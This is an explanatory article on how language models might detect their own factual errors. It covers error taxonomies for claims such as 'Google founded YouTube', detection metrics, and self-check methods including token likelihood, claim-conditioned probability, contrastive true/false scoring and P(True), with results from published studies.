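# Whether Language Models Can Detect Their Own Factual Errors, and How to Test It for a Specific Type of Error

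## What does it mean for a language model to check its own factual claim?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that answers questions, summarises documents and drafts prose by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some of what it writes is false. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it reads well but is unsupported or conflicts with the facts, and they have built many tools to detect such output. Some tools look the claim up. Others use only the model that made the claim, without an encyclopedia, search engine or human reader. This kind of self-check requires few resources and can be used on any topic the model can write about, but the model has to find the mistake using the same stored information that produced it.

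A language model generates text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. After the words "Google acquired", a model might give 20% to "YouTube", 6% to "Fitbit" and a fraction of a percent to "Instagram" (these numbers are invented, and real names often take several tokens). *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) explains why uncertainty is harder to measure in language models than in older kinds of machine learning. A program that sorts inputs into ten classes produces one set of probabilities over ten fixed labels, whereas a language model produces a new set at every token, and the number of possible answers has no practical limit.

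A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to follow. They reflect truth only to the extent that people tend to write true things. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) gives the example of the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Edison improved on existing designs, but the simpler story appears many times in training text, and a model trained on that text will repeat it with apparent confidence.

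### Four signals and what each one needs

A self-check can draw on four signals:

- Token likelihood is the probability a model gives to each piece of text, given what comes before it. A checker combines these probabilities over the claim and treats a low result as a warning.
- Self-assessment puts the claim back to the model and asks whether it is true. The result may be a word, a percentage, or the probability the model gives to the answer "True", which researchers write as P(True).
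- A consistency check samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to separate true from false statements by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

The signals differ in how much access they require. A consistency check needs only the model's output text, so anyone can run one on a commercial service, though *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) identifies the need to generate several answers for each check as a drawback. Token likelihood needs a provider that releases probabilities. A probe needs the model itself, running on hardware the tester controls. Kang and colleagues list P(True) among the methods that need only text, but reading the probability of the word "True" requires the same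 access as token likelihood. Without that access, a tester has to use the model's stated answer or ask many times and count how often it answers "True".

None of the four signals checks a claim against outside evidence, so they can miss a falsehood the model learned in training. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a model as "confidently wrong", because its uncertainty is low and its answers agree. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) cites surveys that found no single uncertainty measure to be uniformly reliable across tasks, datasets or sources of error, so a tester concerned with one type of error has to test for that type.

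Checking a claim against a supplied document is different from checking it against stored knowledge, but published results often mix the two. Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality, which is whether the output matches the world, from faithfulness, which is whether it matches the user's instructions and supplied text. *Face4RAG* (2024), a Chinese benchmark for answers written from retrieved documents, counts a statement as an error if the document does not support it, "even when it is factually correct". Conversely, if a news article wrongly states that Google founded YouTube, an accurate summary repeats the mistake and passes a faithfulness check, though a check against stored knowledge might flag it. Search-based checkers retrieve their own documents before judging a claim, so they can confirm events from after the model's training ended, such as last week's company takeover, but they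 are no longer self-checks.

### A claim as a triple, and the ways it can be false

Splitting a claim into parts makes it easier to say what is wrong with it. One way is to write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Google, acquired, YouTube). That triple is true, but small changes to it give three false claims.

| Claim | Type | Repair by changing the entities | Repair by changing the relation |
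|---|---|---|---|
| Google acquired YouTube | true | none needed | none needed |
| Google acquired Instagram | entity error | Facebook acquired Instagram | Google competes with Instagram |
| Google founded YouTube | relation error | Chad Hurley founded YouTube (with two colleagues) | Google acquired YouTube |
| YouTube acquired Google | role swap | Google acquired YouTube | YouTube belongs to Google |

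Each false claim can be corrected in both columns, so whether the relation is wrong depends on which part of the sentence the reader holds fixed. The definitions in the literature don't resolve this ambiguity. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines an entity error as one where changing a single entity can make the whole sentence correct. "Google founded YouTube" fits this definition, since replacing Google with Hurley corrects it. The paper defines a relation error as a wrong semantic relationship, carried by a verb, preposition or adjective, and the same sentence fits that definition too.

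Huang and colleagues have the same problem with their Edison examples. They label "Edison invented the telephone" an entity error, because the inventor was Alexander Graham Bell, and "Edison invented the light bulb" a relation error, because Edison improved the bulb. The two claims have the same form, so the different labels depend on judging that Edison has a real connection with light bulbs and none worth mentioning with telephones. Even that judgement is questionable, because Edison designed a carbon transmitter that improved the telephone.

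The most open disagreement is over how to classify role swaps. Mishra and colleagues classify "Messi acquired PSG" as a relation error, to be corrected to "was acquired by". In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) classify a swapped subject and object as an entity error. *Face4RAG* has a separate class for these swaps, "Entity Inversion Error". The annotation guide in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) lists "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama" as a relation error that can be corrected by changing "wife" to "husband", but swapping the names would correct it equally well.

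A formal definition can settle such cases, though sometimes in unexpected ways. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents a claim as a relation, a list of entities and optional attributes such as dates and quantities. It introduces one false statement into a reference text and compares it with the original statement. The error is an entity error if only entities differ, and a relation error if the entities match but the relation or an attribute differs. Read literally, this definition makes changing "Google acquired YouTube" to "YouTube acquired Google" an entity error, because each position now holds a different name. It also makes a wrong date a relation error wherever the date counts as an attribute. By contrast, Mishra and colleagues classify Messi's wrong birthday as an entity error, and Pagnoni and colleagues have a separate "circumstance error" for wrong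 times and places. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, has the narrowest definition of these, reserving "relation error" for questions that compare entities with each other.

Human annotators agree less about the type of an error than about whether there is one. Mishra and colleagues had two trained students mark each response from three models, and report 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error but only 60.3% on the exact type. Pagnoni and colleagues used three crowd workers per sentence and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual but 0.39 for the category of error, even among sentences that all three workers had judged false. Two studies that both report results on "relation errors" may therefore have tested quite different things, so a tester has to define the error type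 before collecting any claims.

A workable convention follows the table. An entity error puts a wrong entity into an otherwise correct triple. In a relation error, the entities are real and belong together, but the stated relation is false. A role swap counts as a relation error because the claim names the right pair and gets only the direction wrong. The tester also needs a way to decide whether two entities belong together, such as checking whether a reference database links them. When the tester makes a false claim by editing a true one, the edit determines the label. When a model writes a false claim unprompted, there is no edit to refer to, so the tester has to label it using the convention.

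Wholly invented statements are another type of error. For example, "Google acquired Brellovox in 2011" names a company made up for this sentence, so there is no similar fact for the claim to distort. *HAD* (2025), which pairs a taxonomy with models for detecting errors, distinguishes fabricated entities like this one from fictional attributions, which are invented, unconfirmable stories or quotations about real entities. Invented statements can also be hard to separate from other types. In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) changed a sentence about one of Muhammad's contemporaries to say that he "won a Nobel Prize for Physics". Because the man and the prize are both real, one could call this an entity error and replace him with Einstein, but no sensible reader would think the writer had merely confused who won. The dataset labels it a sentence-level error.

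Models seem to invent things less often than they get real things wrong. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a study of Fanar-1-9B-Instruct's Arabic output, 58.9% of the marked error passages contradicted known facts and 11.1% were fabrications, though the fabricated share rose to 28.7% in geography. Errors labelled as relation errors may be rarer still. Mishra and colleagues found that these accounted for 4.7% of the errors in answers from an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, compared with 42.7% for entity errors. Some of that gap could come from the labelling, since an annotator who first tries to correct an error by replacing the name will often succeed, and so label it an entity error.

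### Terms for measuring a detector

A detector is any procedure that takes a claim and returns a verdict, such as a program that flags "Google founded YouTube" as false. Most detectors compute a score that is meant to be higher for false claims, such as one minus P(True), and flag claims that score above a threshold, such as 0.5.

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, of which 10 are false. A detector flags 26 of them, and 8 of those 26 are false.

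| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all claims that are false | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Recall | share of the false claims that the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False positive rate | share of the true claims that it flags by mistake | 18 of 90, or 20% |
| Precision | share of the flagged claims that are false | 8 of 26, or 31% |

Precision depends on the base rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, the same detector given 50 false and 50 true claims would flag 40 false claims and 10 true ones, for a precision of 80%. Many test sets are balanced this way, but ordinary output usually isn't. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* estimates that between 7% and 12% of tokens were hallucinated in answers from eleven open models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because this estimate counts tokens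 rather than claims, it gives only a rough idea of the base rate for claims.

All of these figures except the base rate change when the threshold moves. Two common measures don't require choosing a threshold. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, the four claims about Google might get error scores of 0.9 for "Google acquired Instagram", 0.6 for "Google founded YouTube", 0.2 for the true claim and 0.1 for "YouTube acquired Google". Two of the three false claims score higher than the true one, so AUROC is 2/3, or about 0.67.

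AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If we go down the same list from the highest score, precision is 1 when the detector has caught one false claim, 1 when it has caught two, and 0.75 when it has caught all three, because by then it has also flagged the true claim. The average of these values, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.92. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate, here 0.75, and the detector ranked the role swap last. AUPRC also depends on which class a study is looking for. The calculation above looks for false claims, whereas Kang and colleagues describe AUPRC as a measure of how well a method ranks correct outputs first, and the two versions give different numbers for the same scores.

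A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives a P(True) of 0.8 are true. Calibration is separate from ranking true claims above false ones. Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.99 to each of five true claims and 0.95 to each of five false ones. Every true claim ranks above every false one, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But the average confidence is 97% when only half the claims are true, and a user who flags claims below 0.5 catches none of the false ones. A cut-off of 0.97 would catch all five without flagging any true claims, but the user would need labelled examples to find that cut-off.

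Conversely, a model that gives 0.5 to all ten claims is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores do not distinguish between them. Kang and colleagues use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean rescaling raw scores onto a common range, which some methods do with the help of labelled examples. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can correct the overconfident model's scores without changing its AUROC, but it cannot improve the model that gives every claim 0.5.

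## Do the probabilities of the words show whether a claim is true?

Token likelihood takes the least extra computation of the four signals, because a language model already computes a probability for every token as it writes. A tester can also score existing text, such as a claim from a newspaper, by feeding it to the model and recording the probability the model gives each token. Either way, the tester has to combine the token probabilities into a single score for the claim.

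### Likelihood and entropy

Let p₁, p₂, … pₙ be the probabilities of the n tokens in a claim, each given the text before it. Their product is the probability of the whole claim. That product is usually tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that a higher score means a less likely text. The result is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

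NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Each extra token adds to the NLL, so long claims tend to look worse than short ones. The length-normalised version, NLL / n, divides by the number of tokens to give the average per token. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to this average and so ranks claims in the same order.

An invented example, in which each word is one token, shows how much the choice matters. In the claim "Google acquired YouTube", a model gives "Google" a probability of 0.01, "acquired" 0.05 and "YouTube" 0.20. The longer claim "Google acquired the video site YouTube" adds "the" (0.30), "video" (0.02) and "site" (0.40). After those words, the model gives "YouTube" a probability of 0.90 and "Instagram" 0.01.

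| Claim | True? | NLL | NLL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google acquired YouTube | yes | 9.21 | 3.07 |
| Google acquired the video site YouTube | yes | 13.74 | 2.29 |
| Google acquired the video site Instagram | no | 18.24 | 3.04 |

The two true claims report the same takeover, but the longer one looks less likely by NLL and more likely by the average. The false claim also has a slightly better average than the short true one, because the predictable words around "Instagram" offset the effect of the one word that makes the claim false.

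Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, whichever token appears there:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy H is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. It depends only on the text before a position, so it is the same before "YouTube" in "Google acquired YouTube" as before "Instagram" in "Google acquired Instagram". Entropy at that word therefore cannot distinguish the true claim from the false one. At best, it can be used to find places in a text where a mistake is likely.

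Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) note in *Certain but not Probable?* that OpenAI and DeepSeek released probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. A tester therefore has to group all the other tokens together, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

### What makes a wording likely

Toney-Wails and Wails also gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model ten instructions involving chance, such as flipping a coin or rolling a six-sided die, and compared the token probabilities with the real odds. GPT-4.1 answered "4" to every request for a die roll, with an average probability of 0.96, although a real die lands on each face with probability 1/6. Asking for a "fair" die lowered the average only to 0.92. The token probability is therefore a good forecast of what GPT-4.1 will write, but not of how a real die will land.

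The probability a model gives a factual claim also depends heavily on how common the words are. Google bought the restaurant guide Zagat in 2011 and has never owned Instagram, but Instagram is a much more common name. A model could easily give "Google acquired Instagram" a higher probability than "Google acquired Zagat".

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures this effect on grammar, where the right answer doesn't depend on any fact. It uses minimal pairs, here a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one feature, and varies how rare the words are. For one type of passive sentence, seven models gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 80.4% of pairs with common words, but in only 65.8% with very rare ones. The effect varied by construction, and one hardly changed. Asking models a yes-or-no question didn't remove the problem. On the same passive sentences, the average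 for six models fell from 91.4% to 76.2%.

Frequency still carries some information about accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, answered factual questions more accurately when the entity in the question was common in that data, and also when the particular name used for it was common. A low likelihood caused by an obscure name can therefore suggest that the model knows little about the subject, but it is much less useful for telling which of two claims about that subject is false.

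A false claim can also get a higher probability because it appears more often than the true one, as with Edison and the light bulb. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training models on mixtures of correct and incorrect solutions to problems. When the wrong solutions followed one coherent rule and made up 60% of the mixture, the model gave the wrong version the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When they made up 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Popular misconceptions are more like these coherent errors than like random mistakes, which have a different effect because they don't form a system that the model can learn.

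Word probabilities also depend on how an answer is phrased. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different tokens. If a model splits its probability between them, each looks uncertain even when the model gives that amount a total probability near 1.

### Separating doubt about the fact from doubt about the words

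Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a token's probability mixes together:

- Which kind of claim comes next. After "She was born in", the text could continue with a place or a year.
- Which wording to use. "America" and "USA" name the same country.
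- Which fact to state. "America" and "Canada" cannot both be right.

Only doubt about the fact bears on truth. Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to isolate it. CCP is the probability of the meaning the model expressed, given the kind of claim it was making. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(meaning | claim type) = P(meaning and claim type) / P(claim type)

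They assume that each meaning belongs to only one type of claim, so that "born in America" is always a claim about place. The top of the fraction is then simply the probability of the meaning. Adding up the probabilities of the individual words gives a formula that a tester can compute:

CCP = (probability of all words with the same meaning) / (probability of all words that make the same type of claim)

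Suppose that after "She was born in", the model gives "America" a probability of 0.30, "USA" 0.25, "1950" 0.35 and "Canada" 0.10, and the text continues with "America".

| Next word | Probability | Relation to "America" | Counts in the top | Counts in the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 0.30 | the word itself | yes | yes |
| USA | 0.25 | same meaning | yes | yes |
| 1950 | 0.35 | different type of claim | no | no |
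| Canada | 0.10 | contradicts it | no | yes |

The plain likelihood of "America" is 0.30, which suggests serious doubt. The entropy is 1.31, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. But CCP is 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85, because Canada is the only option that names a different birthplace.

Fadeeva and colleagues sorted the alternatives automatically with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced each word with each of its ten most likely alternatives and used the model to compare the result with the original. They treated an alternative that entails the original as having the same meaning and one that contradicts it as a rival claim of the same type, and they ignored neutral ones. To get the claim's error score, they set the CCP of function words such as "in" to 1, multiplied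 the values for all the words in the claim and subtracted the product from 1.

This procedure may miss relation errors. CCP compares the text only up to the word in question, so at the verb of "Google founded YouTube", the NLI model compares "Google founded" with alternatives such as "Google acquired". A company can do both, so the NLI model would probably label the pair neutral, which excludes "acquired" from the calculation. If no other alternative contradicts "founded", its CCP is 1, even if the language model gave "founded" a probability of 0.02 and "acquired" 0.30. Any warning would then have to come from the word "YouTube". How often this happens depends on the NLI model and the alternative verbs.

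Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people, with each language model scoring claims from its own text. The labels came from FActScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. These are the AUROC values for English:

| Model | CCP | Probability of the claim | Highest token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
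| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

CCP scores highest with every model, but 0.66 is still far from reliable. The poor result for GPT-3.5-turbo may be partly because OpenAI released only five alternatives per token at the time. Using five instead of ten lowered CCP's score by 0.02 elsewhere. FActScore's labels are also imperfect. They were right 77.2% of the time on 100 claims by Vicuna that two people checked. Measured against the human labels, CCP scored 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the probability of the claim and 0.72 for FActScore. But 100 claims, most of them true, is a small sample for a result as striking as a self-check beating a tool that can consult Wikipedia.

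These models are old now, but CCP still had the best overall performance when Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, compared it with other likelihood methods on 16 models and four European languages. They still consider it too weak for practical use. At strict thresholds, where CCP catches no more than 20% of the false claims, its average precision is 69%, so about three in ten of its warnings are false alarms. They also found that the NLI model can take as long to run as the language model takes to write the text, whereas Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 8%.

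Dentan and colleagues replace the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. If two candidate tokens often have the same neighbours, they can probably replace each other in a sentence, and the method treats them as contradictory. In one example, a model writes a price of $1,699 but also gives a high probability to "499". Those two tokens contradict each other, whereas "an" and "the" later in the sentence don't. The score is high only if the model spreads its probability over several tokens that contradict each other. The method raises precision at the same strict thresholds to 78%, though CCP remains slightly better overall. It might also treat verbs differently from CCP, since "founded" and "acquired" both appear between company names and could count as contradictory.

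### Giving some words more weight than others

Two other methods keep the plain likelihood but change how much each token contributes. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) multiplies a token's negative log-likelihood by a measure of how much the token matters to the sentence:

SAR score = −ln p × (1 − similarity of the sentence with and without the token)

SAR weights each token by how much deleting it changes the sentence. To measure the change, a separate model turns the sentences with and without the token into lists of numbers and compares them. Deleting "the" hardly changes the sentence, so an unexpected "the" adds almost nothing to the score. This method is weaker for names of more than one word. Deleting "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" also changes the sentence little, so SAR gives "Santa" a low weight even though it may well be wrong.

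Focus scores only keywords, mostly names and other informative words, and gives every other token a score of zero. It also corrects for word frequency. It multiplies each candidate token's probability by a weight, the token's inverse document frequency, which is higher for words found in fewer documents. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.90 and a weight of 1, while a rare name has a probability of 0.10 and a weight of 6. The name's corrected probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 0.40. Each keyword's base score is its negative log-likelihood plus an entropy term, both computed from the corrected probabilities.

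The third change raises a token's score when the earlier tokens it depends on have high scores. Focus averages the scores of earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention to each (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text), multiplies the average by 0.9 and adds it to the current token's score. If a biography names the wrong football club, a later phrase that depends on that club also gets a high score, even when it follows predictably from the mistake. The need for attention values is a drawback in practice. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their comparison because fast modern implementations of language models don't make those values available.

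### HalluEntity

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset for testing whether uncertainty scores can find the exact words that are wrong. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 "entities", which are any meaningful units of text, including verbs and prepositions as well as names. Of these entities, 15% are hallucinated.

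The researchers built the labels from existing FActScore data, which splits each biography into short statements marked true or false. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" splits into a true statement about the date and a false one about the place, so the date is labeled "not hallucinated" and "Ramos Mejia" is labeled "hallucinated". GPT-4o transferred these labels to the original text, using two examples that the researchers had annotated by hand. The researchers then checked and corrected its work.

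They tested five scores with 17 open models. The results for Llama3-8B are typical. The last two columns use whichever threshold gives the best balance of precision and recall.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
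| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.15, so likelihood, at 0.17, is barely better than chance. The best threshold for CCP flags everything. Focus is clearly better than both, but more than six in ten of its warnings are false alarms. Within a model family, the larger version usually improved a score by less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma 2, where moving from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised the AUROC of Focus by 0.12.

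Some of Focus's lead may come from scoring only keywords, which are wrong more often than other words, rather than from telling true names from false ones. In these biographies, 33.6% of nouns and 30.9% of proper nouns were hallucinated, compared with 11.7% of prepositions and similar words. Suppose a text has 100 units, of which 50 are keywords, and 13 of its 15 errors fall on keywords. A detector that gives every keyword 1 and everything else 0 would have an AUROC of 0.72 without using any information about the subject. The error analysis by Yeh and colleagues fits this explanation. On names, Focus misses few errors but raises many false alarms, and in one biography it flagged "A Bronx Tale", a film title that was correct.

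Hallucinated words are also more common late in a sentence, making up 36% of the last six words but only 9% of the first six. But likelihood produces more false alarms early in a sentence, when the model has little context, and misses more errors late, when the preceding words make almost any ending look natural. It is therefore least sensitive to a false object at the end of a claim.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies, not any of the 17 models that scored them. Llama 3's scores, for example, measure how improbable the text is under Llama 3, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it. HalluEntity is therefore evidence about one model checking another. Fadeeva and colleagues had objected to this kind of test, arguing that a stand-in model gives biased results because its tendencies differ from those of the model that wrote the text. CCP did better in Fadeeva's experiments, where models scored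 their own text, but those experiments also involved whole claims and very famous people, so the difference in authorship may not explain the gap.

Both datasets consist of biographies, and results on them may not carry over to other material. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, including short questions, long answers and questions about things that don't exist. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed from task to task. The three models tested were from 2023 and had 7 to 13 billion parameters, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact values. But the changes in ranking are a good reason not to choose a score for relation errors just because it came first on biographies.

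### Scoring the same claim as true and as false

All the scores so far start from how likely the text is, then try to correct for the parts of that likelihood that don't concern truth. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, instead score the claim twice and subtract. They place it after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and record the average log-likelihood per token. Then they place it after "The following statement is factually false:" and do the same. The difference is what they call contrastive factual evidence:

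E = (average log-likelihood after "true") − (average log-likelihood after "false")

If E is positive, the claim is a more natural continuation of the "true" prompt. Bayes' rule turns the evidence into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(E + a)), where a = ln(share of claims that are true / share that are false)

When half the claims are true, a is 0. For example, if a claim has an average log-likelihood of −2.10 after "true" and −2.40 after "false", E is 0.30 and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−0.30), or about 0.57. In their main results, Srey and colleagues average E over five differently worded pairs of prompts.

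This is an approximation because it uses the average difference per token, while Bayes' rule uses the difference for the whole claim. If the claim in the example has eight tokens, that difference is 2.40 and the confidence is 0.92. Dividing by length therefore pulls confidence towards 0.5, but it hardly affects ranking. AUROC was 0.689 both with and without the division.

The tests covered 12 models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had a base version, trained only on raw text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The tests used 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages, on six topics including companies and inventions.

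The table gives the results for all ten methods. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and the share of claims that are true, averaged over ten confidence bands. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better for both, and a method that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

| Method | AUROC, English | AUROC, eight languages | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, eight languages | Brier score, eight languages |
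|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between "true" and "false" | 0.778 | 0.689 | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.241 |
| P(True), normalised | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.236 | 0.206 | 0.269 |
| P(True) | 0.618 | 0.591 | 0.349 | 0.339 | 0.379 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.725 | 0.644 | 0.294 | 0.299 | 0.327 |
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.644 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.476 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.552 | 0.567 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.264 |
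| Length-normalised entropy | 0.557 | 0.564 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
| Entropy | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 0.348 |
| Energy (from the model's raw outputs) | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.173 | 0.151 | 0.273 |
| Gen-Z (yes-or-no verdict from a similar contrast) | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.346 | 0.396 | 0.396 |

In English the contrast ranks claims better than plain likelihood and somewhat better than normalised P(True), which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Across eight languages normalised P(True) is ahead by 0.005, well within the margin of error. The contrast's advantage in calibration is also less clear than the averages suggest. Maximum sequence probability has a lower calibration error in six of the eight languages, including English, though with an AUROC of 0.55 it barely separates true claims from false ones. Likelihood, perplexity and entropy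 aren't probabilities of truth. Srey and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, so these measures' poor calibration partly reflects the rescaling.

The contrast is the only method with a better average Brier score than answering 0.5 every time, and the difference is less than 0.01. In Hindi and Thai, its calibration error is very low, at about 0.06, partly because its answers stay close to 0.5. Its AUROC is only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai.

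Training a model to follow instructions made every method worse at ranking. With base models and plain text, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.736 and normalised P(True) had 0.782. With instruction-tuned models and the formatting that chat services use, the contrast fell to 0.652 and normalised P(True) to 0.550. The contrast therefore works better than normalised P(True) in the form in which most people use language models, but 0.652 is still a weak signal, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

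The confidence should also depend on the base rate. If only 10% of the claims in a document are false, a is ln 9, or 2.20, and the claim with evidence of 0.30 should get a confidence of 0.92 rather than 0.57. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but kept a at 0, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. Setting a to match the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04. The AUROC stayed the same.

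### What the subtraction removes

The contrast removes any effect that changes both log-likelihoods by the same amount. For example, if the rare name "Zagat" lowers the average log-likelihood of "Google acquired Zagat" by 1.5 after each prompt, the subtraction cancels the 1.5. It also cancels the effects of unusual phrasing and claim length, to the extent that they change both scores equally.

Srey and colleagues express this as a limit on the calibration error. Suppose the model's two log-likelihoods differ from the ideal ones by errors with the same average and the same standard deviation s, and that the correlation between those errors is r. With the right base rate, the calibration error cannot exceed

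s × √(1 − r) / (2√2)

For s = 1, this limit is 0.35 when the errors are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. The correlation in a real model has to be measured, but the results suggest that the subtraction removes something irrelevant. The difference between the two likelihoods has an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after "true" alone and 0.603 for the likelihood after "false" alone.

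A training experiment also supports this. Srey and colleagues trained a Qwen-3.5 model with 4 billion parameters to give Hindi statements the same evidence score as their English translations. Its AUROC in Hindi rose from 57.0 to 70.5 on a scale of 100. When they instead trained it to match both likelihoods separately, including the part that the subtraction would remove, the AUROC barely changed, at 57.1.

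Anything that affects the two likelihoods differently still affects the score. Some wordings are typical of quiz questions or of articles that debunk myths, and a model may associate them with the word "false" whether or not the claim is true. Mistakes learned from the training text also affect the score. If that text mostly presents Edison as the inventor of the light bulb, a sentence saying so is more likely after "factually true" than after "factually false", which raises its score. For "Google founded YouTube", the subtraction can remove the effect of two very common names, but the rest of the score still depends on whether the model has learned who founded YouTube.

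## Can a model tell that a claim is wrong when it is asked?

A model may write that Google founded YouTube and then answer correctly when asked whether it did. As the model writes, an early choice such as "Google founded" limits what can sensibly follow. When asked about the finished claim, the model has the whole claim as input and only two answers to choose between. Asking also avoids a problem with token likelihood, because different wordings of the same fact no longer compete for probability.

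### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) as a way of measuring this. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question, such as who was the third president of the United States, and sample an answer, such as "James Monroe".
2. Write a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, A for "True" and B for "False".
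3. End the prompt where the model would name an option, and read the probability it gives to A.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40, B 0.55, and other text the remaining 0.05. P(True) is then 0.40, or 0.42 after dividing by the total for A and B. This division matters more when a model tends to begin its reply with something other than A or B. If A gets 0.03 and B gets 0.01, the raw P(True) of 0.03 would make the claim look false, but the normalised value is 0.75. Srey and colleagues also found that the normalised version ranks claims better.

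A tester can also use the last two steps on a claim from a newspaper, because the proposed answer doesn't have to come from the model.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four of the company's models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. They began with existing multiple-choice questions and paired each one once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, though overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

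The models then judged their own answers on five tasks: trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story (Lambada), mathematical word problems (GSM8k) and short computer programs (HumanEval). Only TriviaQA mainly tests the kind of knowledge needed to judge a claim about Google and YouTube.

The model was worse at judging its own answers. With a fixed prompt containing six worked examples, the largest model's P(True) clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but the values were misleading. Almost all of its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, right or wrong. Giving the model 20 solved examples from the same task improved calibration more than it improved how well P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones.

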